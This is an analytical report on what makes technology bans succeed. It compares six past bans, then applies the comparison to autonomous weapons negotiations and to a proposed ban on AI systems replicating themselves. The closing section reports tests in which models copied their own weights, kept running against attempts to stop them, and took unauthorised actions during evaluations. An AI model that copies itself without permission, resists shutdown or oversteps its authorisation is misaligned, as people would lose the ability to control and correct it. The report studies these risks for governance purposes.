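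Her first two traits predict little on their own, because campaigners claim at least one of them for almost every weapon they want to ban. Most failed bans were on weapons that were highly effective and, at the time, irreplaceable. Using her last trait as a predictor is nearly circular, since a ban can hardly succeed without committed states.

| What matters | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
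|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | Ineffectiveness, other means | Military value |
| Kind of harm | Wounds that are hard to treat | Unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects | Perceived horror |
| Threat to the existing order | Disruptiveness, a sign that a ban will fail | Not listed | A reason why rulers want a ban |
| How far armies have adopted it | Novelty, deployment | Not listed | Early bans easier in some ways, harder in others |
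| Wording | Not listed | Clear and narrow | Clarity |
| Seeing breaches | Not listed | A benefit of clear wording | Verification |
| Which states join | Not listed | State commitment | Number of states needed |
| Public pressure | Notoriety | Public concern | Not listed separately |
| Earlier rules | Not listed | Prior regulation | Earlier successes help later ones |

All three lists include military value and the kind of harm a weapon does. Watts puts military value first, as do Scharre and Lamberth, while Crootof declines to rank her traits. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the lists draw on many of the same episodes and Scharre and Lamberth built theirs on the other two.

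### Are only useless weapons banned?

Crootof quotes a scholar who concluded in 1928 that the more efficient a weapon is, the less likely the laws of war are to restrict it. The Hague conferences had allowed high-explosive shells but condemned balloons. Most later experience fits this claim, but the bans on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines are hard to reconcile with it.

Scholars disagree about how useful gas is. Crootof writes that gas has proved useful in many situations, but that the ban on it is still among the most effective in existence. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers into masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. Watts, by contrast, argues that gas mainly frightens or hinders prepared troops and did not win the First World War for either side. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear,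 biological and chemical weapons, adds that conventional weapons can achieve most of the same military aims.

These positions are compatible if a weapon can be useful but replaceable. A well-equipped army that renounces gas still has artillery and aircraft. The ban has held less well where gas is more effective and less risky to use, against people who have no masks and cannot retaliate. Bashar al-Assad's forces, for example, used it on Syrians without fear of a gas attack in return.

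In 2015 Crootof called the mine ban a possible exception too, because the United States had promised the year before to stop producing and acquiring the mines even though it still argued that they had military value. Watts thought patient lobbying had made it possible to regulate even a widely deployed and effective weapon. The mine ban has since become less of an exception, as American policy has reversed several times and five members have left the treaty out of fear of Russia. Scharre and Lamberth had noted that Finland talked of leaving as early as 2014, and that many governments may have felt in the 1990s that they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway.

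The two hard cases therefore support the claim that states will renounce a useful weapon if they can manage without it, and that stigma can tip the decision. This claim is weaker than the claim that only useless weapons get banned, which the cases contradict. A state's ability to manage without the weapon may change after it joins a ban.

### Civilian technologies

Research on civilian technologies is thinner. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated, along with CFCs, genetically modified crops, human genetic engineering and landmines as plausible cases it has not yet studied.

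AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) examines nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately, for example by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It finds that norms tend to be local. France builds nuclear power stations while Italy bans them, and genetically modified crops show a similar pattern. It also finds that scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the silence in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

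The group's main doubt about its cases is whether anyone was really tempted by the technology. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could collect the money. This matters for the first of the seven factors, a small loss from giving the technology up. A loss spread over everyone produces little resistance to a ban, whereas seed companies and soybean growers knew exactly what a ban would cost them. DuPont had a concentrated interest in CFCs, but it ended up supporting the ban.

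Studies of health agreements give evidence on the third factor, rewards and penalties. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad. Most of the officials and experts interviewed four years after its adoption said it had produced no significant change in policy. To explain this, the study cites Hoffman and Røttingen, who concluded that treaties whose aims are not mainly economic need incentives that match the participants' interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise breaches, and well-funded advocates. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* reports later work by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties outside trade and finance have often missed their aims, and that enforcement is the main feature negotiators can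 add to improve them.

### Scoring the six bans

The grid below scores each ban on the seven factors, based on conditions when governments were deciding. A "high" score always favours the ban. The loss and support scores are for the capable states, because a ban's depth depends on them. The cloning column covers a ban on reproductive cloning only.

| Factor | CFCs (1987–90) | Blinding lasers (1995) | Mines (1997) | Cloning (2001–05) | Heritable editing (2018–20) | GM crops (1998–2003) |
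|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small loss | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | Low |
| 2. Harm from those who keep it | High | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 3. Rewards or penalties | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 4. Clear line | High | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| 5. Visible breaches | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| 6. Support from capable states | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
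| 7. Stigma | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Breadth** | Every UN member | 111 states | 162 states | No treaty; over 50 national bans by 2007 | No treaty; 75 national prohibitions in 2020 | No treaty; 17 EU states and a few others |
| **Depth** | High | High | Partial | High, through national rules | High, through national rules | Low |

Bans tended to spread when countries lost little by giving up the technology. Producers expected CFC substitutes within about five years, though at several times the price. The Pentagon saw no military need for lasers that blind, and lasers that only dazzle stayed legal. Western European armies at peace could do without landmines more easily than states with hostile borders could. Hardly anyone needed a cloned baby, and embryo testing already served most couples who might want heritable editing. Growers in the Americas had more to lose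 from a ban on genetically modified crops because they earned good money from them.

One possible factor is whether countries that keep a technology harm those that give it up. One country's CFCs thinned the ozone layer over all the others. Cheap blinding lasers would eventually have reached every army's enemies, though none had them in large numbers when they were banned. Most governments that joined the mine ban were not fighting the wars in which mines were used. Cloning or editing a child in one country does not harm other states, and growing modified maize mostly doesn't either.

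One factor was whether a ban came with rewards or penalties. Only the CFC treaty had trade measures and, from 1990, a fund to pay poorer members' costs. Trade law penalised countries that banned modified crops.

Negotiators could draw a **clear line** around several of these technologies. They could list the banned chemicals, describe a mine as one that a person sets off, forbid the transfer of a cloned or edited embryo to a womb, or define a crop by its inserted genes. The laser rule scores lower because delegates argued over the phrase "specifically designed" and because the same beam can dazzle at one distance and blind at another. Scharre and Lamberth consider the rule a model of simplicity, so they would rate it higher.

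Breaches are easier to detect for some technologies than for others. Genetically modified crops grow in open fields, and a laboratory can test the seed. Air samples and trade records can expose illegal CFCs, though slowly. Injuries reveal landmines in use but not those in storage. An eye injury can have several causes, so it doesn't prove that someone used a blinding laser. Appearance doesn't reveal whether a child was cloned or gene-edited.

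**Bans tended to spread further when states able to use the technology supported them.** The United States pressed for limits on CFCs, and its largest producer came to support them in 1986. France and Germany proposed the cloning treaty, while Britain and China backed a ban limited to reproductive cloning. The United States accepted the ban on blinding laser weapons only three weeks before the conference. Britain and France gave up landmines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Countries able to edit embryos restrained their own scientists but did not press for a treaty. This helps to explain why the international rules are still fragmented and largely voluntary, as *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* describes them. The main countries growing genetically modified crops challenged Europe's halt on approvals at the World Trade Organization.

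**Stigma.** Mines and human cloning attracted the strongest condemnation. Campaigners transferred some of the stigma of poison gas to blinding lasers. Zou and colleagues note that He Jiankui was condemned worldwide, but the summit held that same week called for a pathway to clinical trials. Europeans disliked genetically modified crops far more than Americans did. Shoppers gave up spray cans, but owning a refrigerator carried no stigma.

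### Which factors separate the bans

Adding up the scores doesn't separate the bans that became global treaties from those that didn't. With two points for high and one for medium, CFCs get 10, cloning 8, mines 7, lasers and heritable editing 6 each, and modified crops 5. The most successful ban, on CFCs, scores highest and the least successful, on modified crops, scores lowest, but cloning, which has no treaty, scores above mines and lasers, which each have one. No single factor is high or medium for all three global treaties and low for the other three bans.

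The best predictor of a ban's depth was how much capable states would lose by giving up the technology. They gave up or restricted blinding lasers, cloning and heritable editing, where they had little to lose, but refused to give up modified crops, where they had a lot to lose. Giving up CFCs or landmines meant a medium loss, but the two cases differed on the next two factors. States that kept CFCs harmed everyone else and faced trade penalties, so nearly all the producers joined the ban. Russia, China and the United States faced no comparable pressure to give up landmines. Support from capable states predicted depth almost as well, but it partly depended on how much they would lose.

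How widely a ban spread depended largely on whether governments had a reason to want other countries bound. They had one for CFCs and blinding laser weapons, because a national ban alone would not have protected them. They had little reason to want this for human cloning, gene editing and modified crops, so each country could settle the matter at home. The landmine ban became a global treaty without this motive. Landmines had visible victims and a strong stigma, and a group of middle powers was willing to negotiate without the countries that had the largest armies. Human cloning carried at least as strong a stigma but had no victims.

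Clear wording, easily detected breaches and stigma do not separate the successful bans from the rest. Modified crops have a clear definition and the easiest breaches to detect, yet the ban on them spread least. The most complete ban has the weakest stigma. These factors may still matter. Five of the six bans had a clear line, so the grid cannot show what happens without one, and Scharre and Lamberth's longer record includes rules on submarines and bombing which suggest that vague or unworkable limits fail in war. Detecting breaches probably matters more for keeping a ban than for spreading it, as the illegal CFC-11 from China showed.

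None of the seven factors covers the dispute that blocked the cloning treaty. The grid scores a ban on cloning babies, but many governments insisted on negotiating a ban on all human cloning. That broader ban would have meant a larger loss and less support from capable states, because Britain and China wanted to do the research. The factors would have predicted its failure, so the result depends on which ban the grid scores.

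### Reasons to doubt the pattern

Six cases are too few to test seven factors. With three possible scores on each factor, a ban can have any of 3⁷, or 2,187, profiles. If each factor were instead present or absent at random, with equal odds, the chance of a given factor being present in exactly the three bans that became global treaties would be 1 in 64. The chance of at least one of the seven matching would be 1 − (63/64)⁷, or about 10 per cent. Allowing combinations of factors, as the explanation of depth does, makes a chance match much more likely. Adding cases is difficult because there are few. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) counts only six internationally banned weapons, and it lists poison gas and chemical weapons separately.

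Anyone who knows the outcome will also tend to score the factors to fit it. The US Army had written a requirement for small laser weapons by 1992, so a scorer that year might have rated the loss from a laser ban as medium. The best safeguard is to make predictions before the outcome is known. Crootof (2015) and Watts (2016, *Autonomous weapons*) applied their lists of factors to autonomous weapons and judged a successful ban unlikely. States have still not agreed on one, but this is only one correct forecast, and failure to agree on a ban is common.

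Scharre and Lamberth's table omits weapons that nobody seriously tried to ban. Campaigners and diplomats tend to choose causes they think they can win, so the table's 59 per cent success rate overstates the chance that a ban on a weapon picked at random would succeed.

Technologies that people quietly dropped are missing too. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember failures of arms control better than weapons that were never built. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In England, inventors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need study. It is often hard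 to tell whether the people involved feared the risks or just thought the technology would not work.

The factors also influence one another. In the grid, the scores for loss and for support from capable states never differ by more than one step, probably because governments support bans when they have little to lose. Stigma can result from a ban as well as cause it, so a high stigma score today may reflect the effect of a ban. Crootof notes that military manuals now describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, and that the mine treaty gets much of the credit for the growing stigma against mines.

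Finally, the six bans influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than six independent cases would. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty borrowed its method from the mine ban, and the laser campaign borrowed its imagery from gas. Ratifying a treaty on one subject can also affect whether other countries ratify a treaty on another. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* estimates that US ratification of the 1992 climate convention changed the probability that Brazil would ratify the mine ban.

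## AI-enabled weapons: how the proposed bans measure up

In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Two years later Crootof predicted that a ban would probably fail, and by December 2026 governments had still not begun to negotiate one. Armies want autonomous weapons far more than they wanted blinding lasers. On AI in nuclear command, by contrast, several nuclear powers have said that people must keep control of any decision to launch.

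### What the proposals would forbid

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot predict or limit. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants much the same. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under conditions, such as limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would easily meet such conditions.

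The ICRC borrowed the wording of its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people from the 1997 mine treaty. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", nearly the same words the treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC argues that almost any realistic use against people would risk breaking the laws of war, since the targets could include soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police forces might use such weapons if states developed them.

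The ICRC would let the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but an autonomous weapon might attack it an hour later, when it may be carrying civilians again.

A separate proposal would require a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces could still use AI to analyse satellite images or detect missiles. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal, includes this proposal alongside limits on lethal autonomous weapons.

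### The definition agreed in September 2026

The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2023 they told it to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its text in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

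The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with a result that includes "loss of life", all "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

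Sari thinks the wording leaves important questions open. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which covered only the parts a weapon needs to work. A missile battery may use data from a weather station but can fire without it, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. Under the looser phrase "operating together", a sensor could count merely because it might pass data to a weapon. The group's chair said the two phrases meant the same thing.

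The definition also depends on what a system can do, so it could cover a drone with an autonomous mode even while a pilot is steering it. This matters little for a rule on use, but a ban on possession would cover much ordinary equipment.

The agreed text is weaker than the July draft. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours changing the draft behind closed doors, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation. They removed a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably, which the ICRC had called essential, and a rule that a person must check targets identified by AI before a strike. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

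The July draft already lacked a ban on targeting people, and delegates had dropped the provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch still considered the final text a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

### How many states want a treaty

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions express concern and encourage further talks, but they are not legally binding.

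| Year | For | Against | Abstained | How some major states voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | US for; Russia and India against; China abstained |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | US for; Russia against; China, India and Ukraine abstained |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | US and Russia against; China abstained |

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporting states for 2026. The total is nearly the same as in 2024, but the United States has changed sides.

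More states favour a binding agreement in general than support anything more specific. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring team, counts 130 states that favour such an agreement and 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Of those 76, 70 were among the CCW's 128 parties. Those states had endorsed drafts from before the September cuts.

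A binding agreement has less support among the states most involved in the talks than among UN members as a whole. About two-thirds of UN members support one, but of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the group's March session, 13 did, eight did not and five had not declared a position. This suggests that support is weaker among countries that could build the weapons, though speaking often is only a rough sign of that ability, and the list included small countries such as Panama.

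### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's count halfway through the week. The legal news site Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a few opponents could still block an agreement.

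*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting through the last night. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had added alternatives to its main words, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday the delegates tried a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that was, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

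At about two on Saturday morning, some three hours before the conference ended, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by half past three. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Delegates said privately that Russia was playing a "two-level game", in which a government cites domestic limits to gain leverage in international talks.

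The expert group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference had reason to call this a significant step forward, since the old mandate only allowed the group to formulate elements of an instrument. But as Løvold, who wants a treaty, points out, the United States and Russia can each still veto a binding result.

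### What the governments say

The United States accepts some human involvement but resists a treaty. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and in 2021 American diplomats proposed "a non-binding code of conduct" instead of new law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published it by late September. Russia says existing law is enough. In 2024 it told the UN that it saw no "convincing grounds" for new limits, and in Geneva it cited its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests.

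China sounds closer to the treaty's supporters, but it could join the ban it has proposed without giving up anything useful. It has said it would support a binding agreement when conditions are "ripe", and in 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To count as unacceptable, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed its users' expectations. An army has little reason to want a weapon with all five features.

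India has called a treaty "premature" and wants the discussion to stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Ukraine has the strongest military reason to be cautious about a treaty. In January 2023 its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called fully autonomous attack drones "a logical and inevitable next step".

On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report. In 2024, Austria's foreign minister had called the issue this generation's "Oppenheimer moment". Pakistan told the conference that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General,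 António Guterres, asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia later had nearly the same phrase removed.

### What armies would lose

Armies currently want autonomy mainly because of jamming. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, and the enemy can block the signal as the drone nears its target. With newer guidance software, the pilot picks the target and the drone follows it without a radio link. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that this raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the company Auterion to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this kind.

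These drones probably fall outside the September definition, because a person selects the target. Weapons that select their own targets are rarer. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia was using the V2U, a drone that could search for and select targets. Ukraine was meanwhile testing an automated gun turret against Russian attack drones. Older systems, such as Israel's Harpy, have attacked objects for decades. The Harpy circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Deen describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons in current wars, but includes drones in general, many of which have pilots.

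Armies also use AI to find targets for weapons that people fire. The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover this use if a person decides on each strike. The rule that delegates deleted in September would have covered it, and its deletion suggests that major armies value fast targeting as well as autonomous flight.

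A ban that required a pilot to choose the target but let software do the rest would restrict armies little today. It would restrict them more if jamming made it difficult for pilots even to choose targets, or if an army wanted one pilot to command dozens of drones.

### The seven factors applied

The grid shows scores for three bans, using the same method as for the six earlier cases, so a "high" score always favours the ban. These scores are forecasts because the negotiations have not ended.

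| Factor | Autonomous weapons that target people | Autonomous weapons in general | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small loss | Medium | Low | High |
| 2. Harm from those who keep it | Medium | Medium | High |
| 3. Rewards or penalties | Low | Low | Low |
| 4. Clear line | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 5. Visible breaches | Low | Low | Low |
| 6. Support from capable states | Low | Low | Medium |
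| 7. Stigma | Medium | Low | High |

A general ban would take away missile defences that navies have relied on since the 1980s, so its loss score is low. A ban on AI targeting people would leave those defences alone, and soldiers could still choose human targets themselves. Nuclear powers would lose least from a ban on AI launch decisions, because they have good reason to keep a person involved. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

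Governments might still see some value in automating nuclear retaliation, because they may fear that a surprise attack would kill their leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, though by most accounts it left the final step to a small crew in a bunker. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested that the United States should consider an automated system. Countries with small arsenals and close enemies could find the idea more tempting than the United States does.

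Exposure to other countries' weapons gives governments reasons both for and against a ban. A state that faces autonomous drones has a reason to want its enemy bound by a treaty, but also a reason not to give up its own drones first. The five states that left the mine ban faced the same problem. Most countries are not at risk of invasion and can support a treaty with little risk to their security. Exposure is highest for accidental nuclear war, which would harm nearly everyone.

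Countries would get no material reward for joining any of the three proposed bans, and nobody is seriously suggesting trade penalties for those that stay out. Penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol would also be hard to design, because drones use cameras, motors and chips that companies sell everywhere for civilian products.

"Autonomous weapon" is hard to define, as the September text shows. A ban on targeting people is a simpler idea, but a drone that attacks lorries also kills their drivers. Human control is hard to define as well. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza. The army disputed the account. If it is accurate, a person approved each strike but often had little time to prevent a mistake. Nuclear weapons raise a similar problem, because a president who has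 ten minutes to decide and relies on an AI warning makes the decision in law, though perhaps not in practice.

Breaches of these bans would be very hard to detect. The same drone can attack with or without a pilot's decision, and neither the wreckage nor a video is likely to show which happened. The attacking army's computer logs might, but it would have to hand them over. Vaynman and Volpe put today's drones in the group of technologies for which they found almost no agreements. Nuclear command systems would be even harder to inspect because they are among the most important military secrets.

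Support from capable states is weak except in the nuclear case, where the nuclear powers seem to prefer promises they write themselves. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep human control over decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China jointly affirmed the same principle. Russia joined neither statement. In December 2024 Congress also made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. But in 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, which passed with more than 110 states in favour.

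Public dislike of autonomous weapons is fairly broad. In a 2020 Ipsos survey of 28 countries, conducted for the campaign, 61 per cent of people opposed them. But the question described weapons that few people had seen, and Ukraine's drones have since become a symbol of national defence to many of the country's supporters. Missile defences carry no stigma, while the thought of a computer starting a nuclear war has frightened people for decades, in films as well as in politics.

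How much capable states stood to lose was the best predictor of how deep the earlier bans went, and by that measure a general ban on autonomous weapons would be very shallow. A ban on those that target people might spread widely but stay shallow, as the mine ban did, though it scores lower than the mine ban on clarity, visibility, support and stigma. Restraint on using AI in nuclear launch could be deep without any treaty, like the restraint on human cloning, but other countries would largely have to take it on trust.

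### Are blinding lasers a precedent?

Human Rights Watch argued in its 2015 paper, *Precedent for Preemption*, that the ban on blinding lasers was a model for banning autonomous weapons in advance. In the 1990s, opponents of the laser ban had said, like opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons, that existing law was enough and that a ban would threaten useful technology. Governments responded by drafting a rule that spared ordinary lasers. Human Rights Watch granted that autonomous weapons might change war more than blinding lasers, but saw this as a reason to act more urgently.

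Crootof replied the same year that the laser ban was a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons. The laser ban was narrow and left armies with other ways to do the same job. Autonomous weapons were already in service and offered many military advantages that nothing else could match, and states had not agreed on how to define them.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Human Rights Watch showed that governments can ban a weapon before it is common and still protect related technology. Crootof asked whether armies would agree to such a ban, and events have mostly supported her. In 1995 a senior Pentagon official could find no military requirement for blinding, but thirty years later the Pentagon was paying for drone guidance kits by the tens of thousands.

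Her argument is weaker against a ban confined to weapons that target people. Like the laser protocol, such a ban would forbid one purpose and leave most of the technology alone. In the grid it scores the same as the laser ban on five factors and lower on two, the loss to capable states and those states' support. Both changed in Washington in the summer of 1995. A similar reversal is possible but less likely now, because armies have seen in Ukraine what drones can do. It is also too late for a fully pre-emptive ban if Ukrainian intelligence was right about the V2U.

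### A borrowed campaign strategy

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against "killer robots" with those against blinding lasers and landmines. They concluded that it had copied a strategy designed for a different sort of problem. Campaigners can photograph landmines and governments can count them, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often with software, so there is no single object to ban.

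They also doubted the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. It worked against mines because a mine will never be able to distinguish them, but software may improve until the argument no longer holds. They preferred to argue from human dignity that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it always picks lawful targets. They recommended requiring human control over the use of force instead of banning a category of weapon.

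Some of this advice has influenced the debate, or at least matches its direction, since the September text's main provisions include human judgement and control. But a requirement of adequate human control is less clear than a rule such as "no gas", which Scharre and Lamberth consider easier for armies to follow. The dignity argument does not depend on predictions about future technology, but it gives an army under attack no military reason to hold back. It would best support the narrower ban on targeting people, where the moral objection is strongest and the rule is easiest to state.

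### Taking the talks elsewhere

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as Canada did with landmines in 1996 and Norway did with cluster munitions a decade later. Supporters could also use the General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by vote. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it within days by 154 votes to three. The Assembly held its own consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in 2025, and Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe another new UN forum on military AI in general.

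Outside the CCW, Russia could not have wording removed in late-night negotiations. Supporters of a treaty could restore the ban on targeting people and the rule that a person must check targets, and they could probably finish the treaty within a year or two. It might also strengthen the stigma against these weapons among states that didn't join, as the mine ban did for a while.

Supporters who negotiated a ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would lose most of the countries that build the weapons. The United States, Russia, India and Israel would almost certainly stay away, and nothing in China's record suggests that it would sign a stricter text than its own. Ukraine and the five countries on Russia's border that left the mine ban could hardly renounce a weapon that Russia kept. Not all supporters are ready to leave the CCW either. In September, Brazil delivered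 a joint statement for 47 countries that called for negotiations "within the CCW".

A text adopted in the CCW would have the agreement of the states that matter most, but that helps only if they eventually agree to one that restrains them. Waiting also makes a ban harder to agree on, because each year more armies buy autonomous weapons and train with them, and so have more to lose by giving them up. The CCW could continue its work on other autonomous weapons alongside a separate treaty on those that target people, although Russia and India have objected to parallel talks.

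A separate treaty could also protect its members from being bound alone. Negotiators could adapt the Montreal Protocol's condition for entry into force, so that the treaty would take effect only after a number of major drone producers had ratified it. But a similar condition has kept the nuclear test ban treaty out of force for thirty years.

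## Autonomous replication by AI systems: how a proposed ban measures up

Many armies want autonomous weapons, but no government or company has shown any wish for AI systems that spread from one computer to another without permission. A ban on autonomous replication may still be hard to agree on, because a system would need much the same abilities to replicate as it needs to be useful.

To replicate, an AI system would have to copy its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, to another computer with enough computing power to run it. It would also have to keep running when people tried to stop it. Companies routinely run thousands of identical copies of a popular chatbot, but the proposed bans concern copying that no person has authorised.

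### Three possible bans

Governments could step in at three points. A ban on copying would hold companies and other operators responsible if one of their systems copied itself without permission. A ban on release would prohibit companies from selling or publishing a system able to replicate, even if it had never done so, but would let them build and study one. A ban on training would prohibit them from making such a system.

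The ban on copying would affect almost no useful systems, but it would apply only after something had gone wrong, when it might be impossible to find every copy. The ban on training would apply earliest and restrict useful systems the most. The ban on release would most burden developers that publish their weights for anyone to download, because users can strip the safeguards from a published model and the developer cannot take it back.

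Scientists have mostly asked for the strictest version of the ban. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers from China and Western countries, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Their definition of copying included making a new system of similar or greater ability.

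The best-known appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Jennifer Doudna also signed, though she had not signed the 2019 call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing.

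The signed text does not specify any red lines. The organisers list examples separately and say the campaign does not endorse any of them. Their example on replication would prohibit developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

Both wordings tie replication to self-improvement, which could make a ban harder to agree on. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so a ban on self-improvement would disrupt their work far more than a ban on replication. The UN's cloning talks failed after some governments tied a universally supported ban to one that many governments opposed.

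### What AI systems can do

Researchers have mostly tested parts of the ability to replicate. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that two openly available models had each made a working copy of itself on a machine the researchers controlled, which is much easier than spreading across the internet. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results on 20 kinds of task that replication would involve. The best model succeeded more than half the time on 15 of them, but AISI concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating. It later reported success rates on such tests of 5 per cent for models from 2023 and 60 per cent for the best models of 2025.

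The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite a 2024 evaluation by Google DeepMind, in which experts forecast when AI systems would be able to replicate across the internet. The earliest date was late 2025, and the median was 2027.

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs.

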